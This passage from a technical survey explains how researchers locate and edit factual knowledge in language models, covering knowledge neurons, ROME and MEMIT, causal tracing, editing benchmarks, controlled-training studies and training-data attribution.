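Here $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is $w$. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. Because only one neuron changes, the exact integral equals $P(\bar{w}_i) - P(0)$, the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero. If "Dublin" has probability 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.15.

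A neuron can score highly because it responds to a particular wording, so the researchers used several paraphrases of each fact. For each paraphrase, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. Of these, they kept the neurons that recurred in most paraphrases. They started the cutoff for "most" at 70 percent and moved it in steps of 5 points until a relation's facts had two to five neurons on average. The overall average was 4.13 neurons per fact. This is weak evidence that facts are concentrated in a few neurons, because the researchers adjusted the cutoff to produce a small number.

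Silencing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 percent. Silencing neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered the probability by 1.47 percent. The test is partly circular, since the score used to choose a fact's neurons already measures what happens when a neuron goes to zero. The effect is also modest, because a 29 percent fall takes the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to about 0.43, which may leave it as the top answer.

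Dai and colleagues also edited facts by subtracting the embedding of the old answer (the learned vector for that word) from each knowledge neuron's value vector and adding eight times the embedding of the new answer. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 percent of cases. The same edit to random neurons never succeeded. However, a neuron's value vector affects the output only in proportion to the neuron's activation, so editing a neuron that is inactive on the prompt has no effect. The random neurons may have failed only because they were inactive. Editing other neurons that are as active on the prompt as the knowledge neurons would be a fairer comparison.

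"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" tested erasing a whole relation by setting the values of its 20 most common knowledge neurons to zero. The paper measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. For places of birth, perplexity rose by 106.6 percent on the erased relation and by 1.1 percent on others. The neurons were therefore somewhat specific to the relation. They were less specific to individual facts, since two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

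### The same method finds neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied this procedure to grammar. BERT had to fill the blank in sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses", where "those" is right and "that" is wrong. One neuron met the criteria for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Silencing it also made other plural words, such as "two" and "several", less likely. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammar was about as localized as facts, and its neurons were in the same upper layers.

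The neuron's effect did not match the grammatical rule exactly. Silencing it lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often precedes a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of which words occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

Silencing the neurons rarely changed which word the model preferred. The largest drop in the share of correct choices was from 100 to 94.8 percent. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues. In that evaluation, edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

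The grammar result doesn't rule out neurons that store facts, because an MLP could store both facts and grammar. It shows that the attribution score finds neurons that influence a chosen word, whatever the reason. The low success rates are more direct evidence against the idea that a fact is stored in a handful of neurons, since most of the network's support for the old answer remained after the edit.

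### ROME and its update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing, follows the per-layer reading of the MLP. It edits the matrix $W$ that turns a layer's pattern of neuron activity (the key) into the layer's output (the value). To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the experimenter

1. records the key $k_*$ at "Tower" in the chosen layer,
2. searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when the layer outputs it there, and
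3. changes $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$.

Benz and colleagues give the update as

$$\hat{W} = W + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = (v_* - W k_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The first factor is the difference between the desired value and the current one. In the matrix $C = KK^\top$, the columns of $K$ are a sample of the keys that the layer produces on ordinary text. Of all updates that map $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$, this one causes the smallest total squared change in the layer's output on the sampled keys.

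A two-dimensional example shows what happens to other facts. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 1)$. The layer currently maps $k_*$ to $(1, 0)$, so the difference is $(-1, 1)$ and

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(0, 1)$ is perpendicular to $k_*$, so its value stays the same. The key $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlaps with $k_*$, so it receives 0.6 times the change, and its value moves from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. If this key belonged to another Paris landmark, the edit would have disturbed a fact that nobody meant to change.

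The matrix $C$ can reduce such damage. Suppose the sample contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ once each and $(0.6, 0.8)$ nine times. The last column of the table shows the values after an edit with this sample:

| Key | Value before | After, $C$ = identity | After, $C$ from the uneven sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |
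| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |

The common key now moves much less, but the rare key, which didn't move before, moves a lot. The update disturbs keys in the sample less because it shifts the change onto keys that the sample lacks.

These steps don't require the layer to have stored the original fact. The search for $v_*$ uses the model's final answer, and the update subtracts whatever value the layer produced before, even if that value had nothing to do with Paris. ROME could therefore succeed in any layer, as long as later layers can use that layer's output at "Tower".

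### Many edits at once

MEMIT, a successor by Meng and colleagues, inserts many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. For a single fact, this spreading is its only difference from ROME. Within one layer, the experimenter collects the keys of the edited facts in a matrix $K_*$ and the changes their values need in a matrix $R$. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, show that MEMIT's update for a first batch of facts approaches

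$$\Delta = R\,(K_*^\top C^{-1} K_*)^{-1} K_*^\top C^{-1}$$

as its penalty for disturbing other keys shrinks towards zero. With one fact, this is the ROME formula. With a larger penalty, MEMIT gives up some accuracy on the new facts to protect the old ones.

The sample for $C$ usually comes from Wikipedia. Kwon and colleagues argue that this protects encyclopedic facts but leaves other abilities unprotected, like the rare key in the example. They made 2,000 edits to an OLMo 2 model with MEMIT, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 35.2 percent when $C$ came from Wikipedia and 48.5 percent when it came from the model's original mix of training texts. Their method uses text that the model generates. After 20,000 edits to Qwen3 8B with another editor, AlphaEdit, accuracy on GSM8K was 79.9 percent with the self-generated sample and 10.9 percent with Wikipedia.

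The usual test for side effects would miss this damage because its questions cover facts of the same kind as the edited ones. An edit can therefore appear precise even though it changed weights that unrelated tasks depend on.

Overlapping keys also limit what an edit can express. The president of the United States was Biden in 2023 and Trump in 2025, so an update should change one answer and keep the other. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, found that in Llama 3 8B the vectors at the subject's last token were almost the same for two dates, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 in layers 4 to 8. For any two keys,

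$$\lVert \Delta k_1 - \Delta k_2 \rVert \le \lVert \Delta \rVert\, \lVert k_1 - k_2 \rVert$$

so an update of moderate size changes both values by nearly the same amount. Huang and colleagues call this a geometric limit that no optimizer can overcome. Strictly, a very large update could separate two keys that are not identical, but it would put other facts at risk.

The method searches for a single value that makes the model give the right answer for both dates, and lets later layers combine it with the date in the prompt. On Llama 3, this raised the paper's measure of consistency across dates by 23.3 points over the best existing method. In this case, the edited layer supplies an intermediate value that later layers turn into "Biden" or "Trump", depending on the date.

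### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues used average causal traces to decide which layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this choice fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) completed correctly. Many of the traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT work well, with some peaking in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

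For each fact, the researchers ran ROME separately at nine layers between the first and the last. They measured success by the rewrite score,

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

which is 1 if the edit makes the new answer certain and 0 if it has no effect. An edit that raises the new answer from 0.02 to 0.90, for instance, scores 0.90. They compared this with the tracing effect at the same layer, meaning the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer.

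If facts were easiest to edit where tracing finds them, the two numbers would rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default layer for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score and reported $R^2$, the share of its variation that each regression explains:

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | $R^2$ |
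|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Knowing where tracing placed a particular fact added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer already explained.

ROME's average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. One possible objection is that these scores varied too little to leave much to predict, so the choice of layer may mainly explain why edits to the last layer fail. Other experiments in the study weaken this objection, because the result also held for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, for GPT-2 XL, for facts from another dataset, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of tracing them.

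A second objection is that inserting a falsehood is a poor match for causal tracing, which measures how the model recovers a true answer. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks. In one of their examples, the prompt says that the Autonomous University of Madrid is located in, and the model should answer "Spain":

| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | normal | make "Sweden" more likely |
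| Tracing reversal | normal | make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | normal | make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | normal | make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | noise added to the subject | make "Spain" more likely |

They ran each task with ROME, with MEMIT on five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning, which caps how far each weight can move, on one layer and on five. The choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in edit success on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain than in the original experiment. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Its clearest contribution, about 3 points, came when fine-tuning was used for fact forcing, the task designed to resemble causal tracing most closely. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.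 The erasure result is particularly hard to reconcile with the inference that tracing shows where facts are stored, since one would expect deleting a fact to require finding it.

### Why editing works where tracing finds little

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model accumulates in earlier or later layers. In their summary, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. They acknowledge, however, that layers are not interchangeable and that shuffling them severely damages a transformer, so it should matter where new information enters the residual stream. They leave this conflict unresolved.

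"Does Localization Inform Editing?" doesn't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing measures which activations carry information about the answer on one prompt, whereas editing tests which weights can change that answer. Traces did help with the coarser choice of which token to edit at, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens. The negative result concerns the choice of layer for an individual fact, and it comes from short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

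Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about behaviours whose locations researchers had identified and then confirmed by changing the model's internal representations. An edit at a random location may fail only because the experimenter chose a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore adapted alignment methods, which train a whole model towards a desired behaviour, to find the best edit at any given location. In their example, where the evidence for localization had at first looked strong, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as aligning the full model.

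They conclude that a successful local edit gives little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. Their edits changed representations instead of weights, so the result doesn't transfer directly to ROME. But it exposes a weakness in many comparisons with random components, including the one for knowledge neurons, which applied the same fixed formula to every neuron. A fair comparison would use the most effective edit for each location.

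### What the editing datasets measure

Researchers judge edits with several datasets, which differ mainly in the follow-up questions they ask. The examples here use the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome:

- zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) consists of questions and answers. It tests whether the new answer also appears when the question is rephrased, and whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same.
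- CounterFact supplies false answers, so the model is unlikely to have learned them already. Its paraphrases begin with unrelated text, and its neighbouring prompts ask about similar subjects with the same true answer. Notre-Dame, for example, should stay in Paris.
- MQuAKE asks questions that need several facts. The tower's new country should be Italy, and the official language there should be Italian.
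- RippleEdits tests a wider range of consequences, including questions that use another name for the subject. It also checks that other facts about the subject, such as the tower's height, have not changed.
- KnowEdit collects several datasets, including zsRE, to cover adding and erasing knowledge as well as changing it.

An edit that works on the edited sentence and its paraphrases often fails on facts that follow from it. In an example Niu and colleagues take from the 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues, an edit changes where Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to Harvard, so the model's answer about the city where he went to university should change from Dublin to Boston. Methods that succeeded on about 90 percent of paraphrases succeeded on only about 50 percent of such questions.

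In their own tests, Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL say that the capital of Canada is Rome, but the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. The synonym test is fairer than the reversal test, because models often fail to reverse facts that they learned in ordinary training, and an edit about Canada should arguably leave Rome as the capital of Italy too.

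*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026, a different researcher of the same name) isolates the failure on two-step questions in small models with artificial facts. Niu edited facts in an ordinary transformer and in versions with an added memory that several layers read. After successful edits, the ordinary transformer gave the updated answer to at most 3 percent of the two-step questions it had answered correctly before, compared with 71 to 96 percent for the versions with a memory. One explanation is that the ordinary transformer's two-step answers rely on weights that the edit didn't touch. If so, a changed answer to a direct question shows that the edit changed one route to the fact, while another route kept the old version. Each design had only five training runs, and the result may not carry over to models trained on natural text.

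### Scores that supply part of the answer

The usual way to score an edit can make it look more successful than it is. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) criticizes tests that feed the model part of the correct answer. Suppose the new answer is "Rio de Janeiro" but the edited model would say "Paris" on its own. The standard test supplies "Rio" and checks whether the model predicts "de", then supplies "Rio de" and checks for "Janeiro". The model can get two of the three words right without changing its answer. Sok and colleagues' cueing experiments show how much one correct token can help.

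*The Mirage of Model Editing* compares this scoring with a test closer to real use. The table gives the success rates on the edited question for a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. MEND trains a second network to produce the weight changes, and QAEdit is a dataset introduced in the same work:

| Method | zsRE, standard | zsRE, realistic | CounterFact, standard | CounterFact, realistic | QAEdit, standard | QAEdit, realistic |
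|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.000 | 0.562 | 1.000 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.611 |
| MEND | 0.967 | 0.288 | 0.997 | 0.478 | 0.942 | 0.333 |
| ROME | 0.964 | 0.741 | 0.996 | 0.836 | 0.955 | 0.585 |
| MEMIT | 0.950 | 0.685 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.929 | 0.552 |

Each edit started from the original model, so damage from earlier edits can't explain the lower scores. On zsRE, MEND scored slightly above ROME under the standard test but far below it under the realistic one. Differences between methods, or between layers, could therefore come from how edits are scored. A more basic problem for inferring where facts are stored is that some edits counted as successes have not made the model state the new fact.

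### Inside two edited models

An edited model can give the new answer but compute it differently from an answer it learned in training. Benz and colleagues showed this in July 2026 with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Before the edit, the model completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". In the logit lens, the first hint of this answer was "Cape", which entered the top ten tokens at layer 39. "South" became the top token at layer 42.

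The researchers then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany. "Germany" was the top token as early as layer 24, 15 layers before the first sign of South Africa in the original model and 18 layers before "South" became the top token there. Editing layer 7, which causal tracing recommended, gave similar results. Benz and colleagues infer that the edit did not update the model's existing knowledge in the way editors intend.

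This is only one fact, and South Africa may have been present before layer 39 in a form that the logit lens can't decode. But ROME's design could plausibly explain the difference. It searches for any $v_*$ that makes "Germany" likely at the end, so it can choose a value that pushes directly towards that word, even if that value doesn't resemble the one the model would have learned from text about Musk.

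Another edit damaged the whole model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to place China on the continent of Antarctica, perplexity on ordinary text rose fiftyfold. Earlier studies had found that ROME can cause such a collapse when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The denominator in the update formula is then far outside its normal range, which makes the change to the weights enormous. In this case, the denominator and the weight change each differed from their usual values by three orders of magnitude.

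Two other edits confirmed that the collapse needs both conditions. Editing "Sri Lanka", a subject of several tokens at the beginning of the prompt, did not harm the model, and neither did editing "Germany", a single-token subject in the middle. R-ROME, a corrected version of the method, also handled the China edit without a collapse. The collapse therefore came from a fault in the editing procedure, and was not a sign that the layer held something essential about China.

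### From controlling an answer to storing a fact

If an edited model generates paraphrases of the new fact and keeps its other abilities, the experiment shows that editing that region can change the fact. The region is special only if the best edits of the same size work less well elsewhere. Evidence from GPT-J suggests that ROME would often fail to single out a region this way, because its edits succeed in almost every layer.

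Even the region that does best in this comparison may only be a convenient place to intervene, since later layers may use its output more easily. Erasing a fact is a more direct test than replacing it, but a late layer could learn to suppress "Paris" while earlier layers still supply it. Probes, reworded questions and questions that depend on the fact can reveal such remnants. If "Paris" reappears, the edit blocked one route to the answer and left the association in place. If it doesn't, the edited region is more likely to be where the fact was stored, though the tests may have missed another route.

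A failed edit is equally hard to interpret. The fact may be stored elsewhere, the method may have chosen a poor update, or several layers may each hold enough information to restore the old answer. Ordinary pretrained models come with no record of where training stored the fact, so experimenters can't check which explanation is right.

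## Experiments on models whose training data is known

Researchers who study a finished model usually can't tell how often its training texts stated a fact, or in what words. The model may answer a test question correctly because its training data included a copy of the question from the web. Some researchers therefore train their own models on texts that they have written or annotated. They can change one property of the texts, such as the wording, train a second model from scratch, and compare the two models. Any difference in the answers beyond the usual variation between training runs then comes from that change.

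This design lets researchers control what a model is trained on, but not which weights store it. They still need probes and interventions to find those weights, except in a benchmark that injects facts into chosen weights.

### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, depends on the employer. They used one of about 50 templates to write a sentence for each attribute, such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." The person's name appears only in the first sentence. Because the first five values are random, a model can't infer someone's employer from their degree or their birthplace from their name.

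Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it the question format, and tested it on questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

With one biography per person, the model learned to recite the texts, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99 percent accuracy. Yet it answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. Larger models with 682 million parameters, which saw each biography 1,350 times, also failed. More varied biographies solved the problem:

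| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes to predict each attribute from the last layer's vectors at several points in a biography. In the model that had seen one biography per person, a probe for the employer was about 2 percent accurate, close to guessing, until the token just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university, but a question supplies only the person's name.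 In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could read all six attributes before the text had mentioned any of them.

The comparison between models is strong evidence that training on varied text enables a model to answer questions about the facts it has learned. The explanation based on where the model stores those facts is less certain, because nobody tested whether changing the vectors at the name would change the answers. However, probe accuracy on the name alone closely matched question-answering accuracy across the datasets.

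These models contain clear examples of what Calderon and colleagues call facts that a model has encoded but doesn't know. Researchers using WikiProfile have to rule out that a model guessed the fact from the passage, but the values here are random, so a model that recites them must have stored them.

Two other changes raised accuracy for people whose own biographies were not varied. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 percent, even with one biography per person. They also tried adding 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy for the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although the fine-tuning questions were all about celebrities. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the benefit depended on the celebrities' biographies being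 similar in form to the original ones.

### Two bits per parameter

In a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated how much knowledge a model can store. They measured it in bits. Picking one of 200 birth cities takes $\log_2 200$, or 7.6 bits. If training leaves a model undecided between two equally likely cities, one bit is missing, so the model has stored 6.6 bits even though it will name the right city only half the time. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the number of bits per parameter is

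$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0 + \log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\ln 2}\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), and $S_0$ is the number of combinations of attributes. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ measure the model's remaining uncertainty about names and attributes, and dividing them by $\ln 2$ converts them to bits. A perfect model has $p_2 = 0$ and generates each of the $N$ names with equal probability, so $p_1 = \ln N$. With 100,000 people, each contributes 47.6 bits for the attributes and 10.6 for the name, so the total is 5.8 million bits. At two bits per parameter, a model would need about 2.9 million parameters to hold them.

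GPT-2 models with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters reached a peak of about two bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. This figure applies when each fact appears 1,000 times in training and the text contains only biographies. Other conditions gave different results:

| Condition | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 1,000 appearances per fact | about 2 bits per parameter |
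| The same, with weights compressed to 8 bits after training | about 2 |
| The same, with weights compressed to 4 bits | about 0.7 |
| 1,000 appearances, no MLP layers | about 2 |
| 100 appearances | about 1 |
| 100 appearances, no MLP layers | more than 1.5 times lower than with MLPs |
| 100 appearances, with seven eighths of the text about other people who rarely recur | about 20 times lower than without that text |
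| The same, with a special token before each useful text | about 2 times lower |

The result without MLPs shows that attention layers can store facts if a model has nothing else to store them in. This undermines any argument that facts must be in the MLPs because attention couldn't hold them, but it doesn't show that attention layers store facts in an ordinary transformer.

Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. They extrapolate this from models less than a tenth of that size. Web text also contains many details that appear only a few times, a condition that reduced capacity twentyfold in their experiments.

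Other estimates differ from two bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Morris and colleagues' figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which comes from a study that separated memorization from generalization. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. These studies measured different things under different training conditions, so the two-bit figure doesn't apply to every model.

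### The stages of learning a fact

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to track a model's knowledge during training. Their standard model had eight layers and 44 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. They tested its recall of facts about each person with sentence templates that the training data had not used for that person, so it couldn't succeed by reciting a sentence. For comparison, they calculated the best score possible using only how common each university or employer was, without any information about individuals.

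The model learned in three stages. It first learned the overall frequencies and quickly reached the comparison score. Its performance then stayed at a long plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, it began to learn facts about individuals.

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the attention patterns needed for recall develop during the plateau. If the model doesn't attend to the name when it predicts an employer, a wrong prediction does little to correct what the weights store about that name. To test this, they saved a model at various points in training. They then trained a new model from scratch and replaced its attention patterns throughout training with those of a saved model. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the saved model's plateau. Patterns from early in training, when the saved model attended mainly to words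 such as "works for", were worse than those of an untrained model.

This experiment intervenes on learning and shows that the attention patterns can remove the delay. An ordinary patching experiment couldn't have revealed this, because it intervenes on a finished model's answer. The evidence about which heads matter is weaker, because Zucchet and colleagues replaced all the patterns together.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, but the final stage was slower because the model had fewer chances to learn about the rarer people. Training on a small group first and then on everyone gave better results than using either an even or an uneven mixture throughout. When a model learns a fact therefore depends on more than how often the fact appears, since other facts may already have trained the attention needed to recall it.

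As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it began to make confident false predictions about people it had never seen. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The most likely cause is that the new facts disrupted associations in the MLPs, because the model's attention patterns hardly changed and a network with one MLP layer and no attention showed the same behaviour on a simpler task. Including some of the old biographies in the fine-tuning data reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the initial drop.

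### LMEnt: real facts in an annotated corpus

In September 2025, researchers released a set of models trained on real text whose contents they had labelled. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, used English Wikipedia, which comes to 3.6 billion tokens, and marked about 400 million places where the text mentions an entity. They linked each mention to the entity's identifier in Wikidata, a public database. Three sources supplied the links:

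- Wikipedia's own hyperlinks identify entities reliably, but editors usually link only the first mention in an article.
- An entity-linking model matches other names to entities by their context. In an article about the American football player Josh Allen, "Buffalo" can mean his team, the Buffalo Bills, or the city.
- A coreference model groups expressions that refer to the same thing, so that "the team" gets the same identifier as "Buffalo Bills".

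The linking model gives each match a confidence score, and the coreference method scores an expression by the identifiers found elsewhere in its group. Gottesman and colleagues then divided the articles into 10.5 million chunks for training. Each chunk comes from a single article, and none ends in the middle of a mention. The models train on the text of these chunks without the labels. A searchable index finds the chunks that mention an entity and the training steps that used them.

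There are 12 models, with 170 million, 600 million or 1 billion parameters, each trained for one, two, four or six passes over the corpus. The researchers released about 4,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved every 1,000 training steps. On PopQA, the best of these models scored 7.4 percent overall, compared with 8.7 percent for Pythia-1.4B and 13.9 percent for OLMo-2-1B, which had far more training data. On questions whose subject and answer often appear together in Wikipedia, the scores were 66, 67 and 74 percent, respectively. The models are therefore reasonable for studying common facts, but they answer few questions about rare facts correctly.

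Gottesman and colleagues compared their index with string search by looking up 1,000 entities and having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge up to 100 retrieved chunks per entity and method. The index found more correct chunks than the string searches for 66.3 to 80.4 percent of entities, depending on the search. Its precision, the share of retrieved chunks that were correct, stayed at 97 percent or higher as it returned more chunks. Precision fell to 84 percent for a case-sensitive string search for the standard name and to 27 percent for a case-insensitive one that included aliases. Including aliases can do more harm than good because many are ambiguous, such as "City of Light" for Buffalo.

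These searches only imitated existing tools, including infini-gram. Removing the coreference labels made little difference, but the comparison may also undervalue them because the judge often couldn't tell from a single chunk whom "his" referred to.

### Frequency, wording and forgetting

Gottesman and colleagues used the index to count how often a subject and its answer appeared in the same chunk. This count matched the models' accuracy better than did the page views of either entity or the number of chunks that mentioned each one. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on pairs that appeared together in at least 100 chunks.

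They also tested the 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and counted which facts it had gained or lost. Facts that appeared more often were more likely to be learned, but also more likely to be forgotten. The model gained 8 percent of facts that appeared one to ten times between tests and lost 5.2 percent of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. This may be partly because it already knew more of the frequent facts and so had more of them to lose. A fact counts as forgotten if the model switches to another answer, even though the fact may still be in the weights.

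Recall may also depend on how the text refers to entities. Among frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of training steps in which the text named both entities explicitly, instead of using an expression such as "he" or "the 47th president". The rarest facts showed no such difference. The result for frequent facts agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, in which replacing pronouns with names made facts easier to retrieve with questions. However, the LMEnt result is only a correlation, and the facts may differ in other ways. Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing the indirect expressions with names and retraining, which would directly test whether explicit naming improves recall.

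Another experiment tested whether a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", would make the model give the false answer. It did so more often when the true pair was rare in the training data, and when the model's own answer had alternated between right and wrong during training. Strongly learned facts therefore seem harder to override from the prompt, though this doesn't show that they would be harder to edit in the weights.

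### Searching open training corpora

Researchers can also look for facts in the training data of larger models if the developers have published that data. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine for phrases of any length in a trillion tokens of text. Such engines use a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there, so all copies of "The Eiffel Tower is in" are next to each other. A search can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

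*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to trace a model's output to matching text in trillions of training tokens. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the tool finds the longest passage starting at each word of the output that also occurs in the corpus. It then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. For a paragraph about Celine Dion, the matches include "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The tool retrieves documents that contain such matches and ranks them by similarity to the output.

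OLMoTrace finds only exact matches, so it can miss a source that uses different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 29.7 to 45.3 points below a competing method's. Each new name broke the text into short matches that many documents shared. Paraphrasing a fact can have the same effect. A document that says "Gustave Eiffel's company built its iron tower in the French capital" supports the answer "Paris" but shares almost no phrase with "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

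### Stating a fact and causing it to be learned

Even if a search finds a document that states a fact, the model may have learned the fact from other documents. The direct test is to remove the document $z$ from the corpus $D$, train the model again, and measure the difference:

$$I(z) = \log p_D(\text{Paris}) - \log p_{D \setminus z}(\text{Paris})$$

A positive value means that the document made "Paris" more likely. Testing every document this way would take a training run for each, so training-data attribution methods estimate the influence, many of them using gradients. A training step on $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_z$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on that document and $\eta$ is the step size. This step lowers the loss on the answer "Paris" by approximately $\eta\, g_z \cdot g_q$, where $g_q$ is the gradient of that loss. The estimate is high when learning the document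 and learning the answer require similar changes to the weights.

Redundancy complicates this definition, as it does for components inside a model. If a hundred documents say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each has an influence near zero, even though removing all hundred might make the model lose the fact.

Some tests of attribution methods have confused the texts that influence a model's answer with the texts that state the fact. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark called FTRACE-TREX, in which researchers fine-tune a model on short texts and select the facts it gets right only after fine-tuning. An attribution method then has to find the texts that express each fact. A method would lose points for correctly identifying an influential text about something else.

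*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) tested methods for tracing a model's factual predictions to its training data, using a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. Its gradient-based method was the best at finding examples that influenced the model's predictions. BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many influential examples stated the fact, but others strengthened the model's general associations with a type of relation, a common entity or a name. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, these might include texts that place other French landmarks there.

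The invented biographies provide a clearer separation because the researchers retrained the model. The celebrities' biographies contained no information about the other 100,000 people, but adding them made the model able to answer questions about those people. When each person had one fixed biography containing every fact, the model memorized the biography but could rarely use it to answer questions. Researchers could not have predicted these results from exact phrase matches or counts of relevant documents.

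### From invented people to the web

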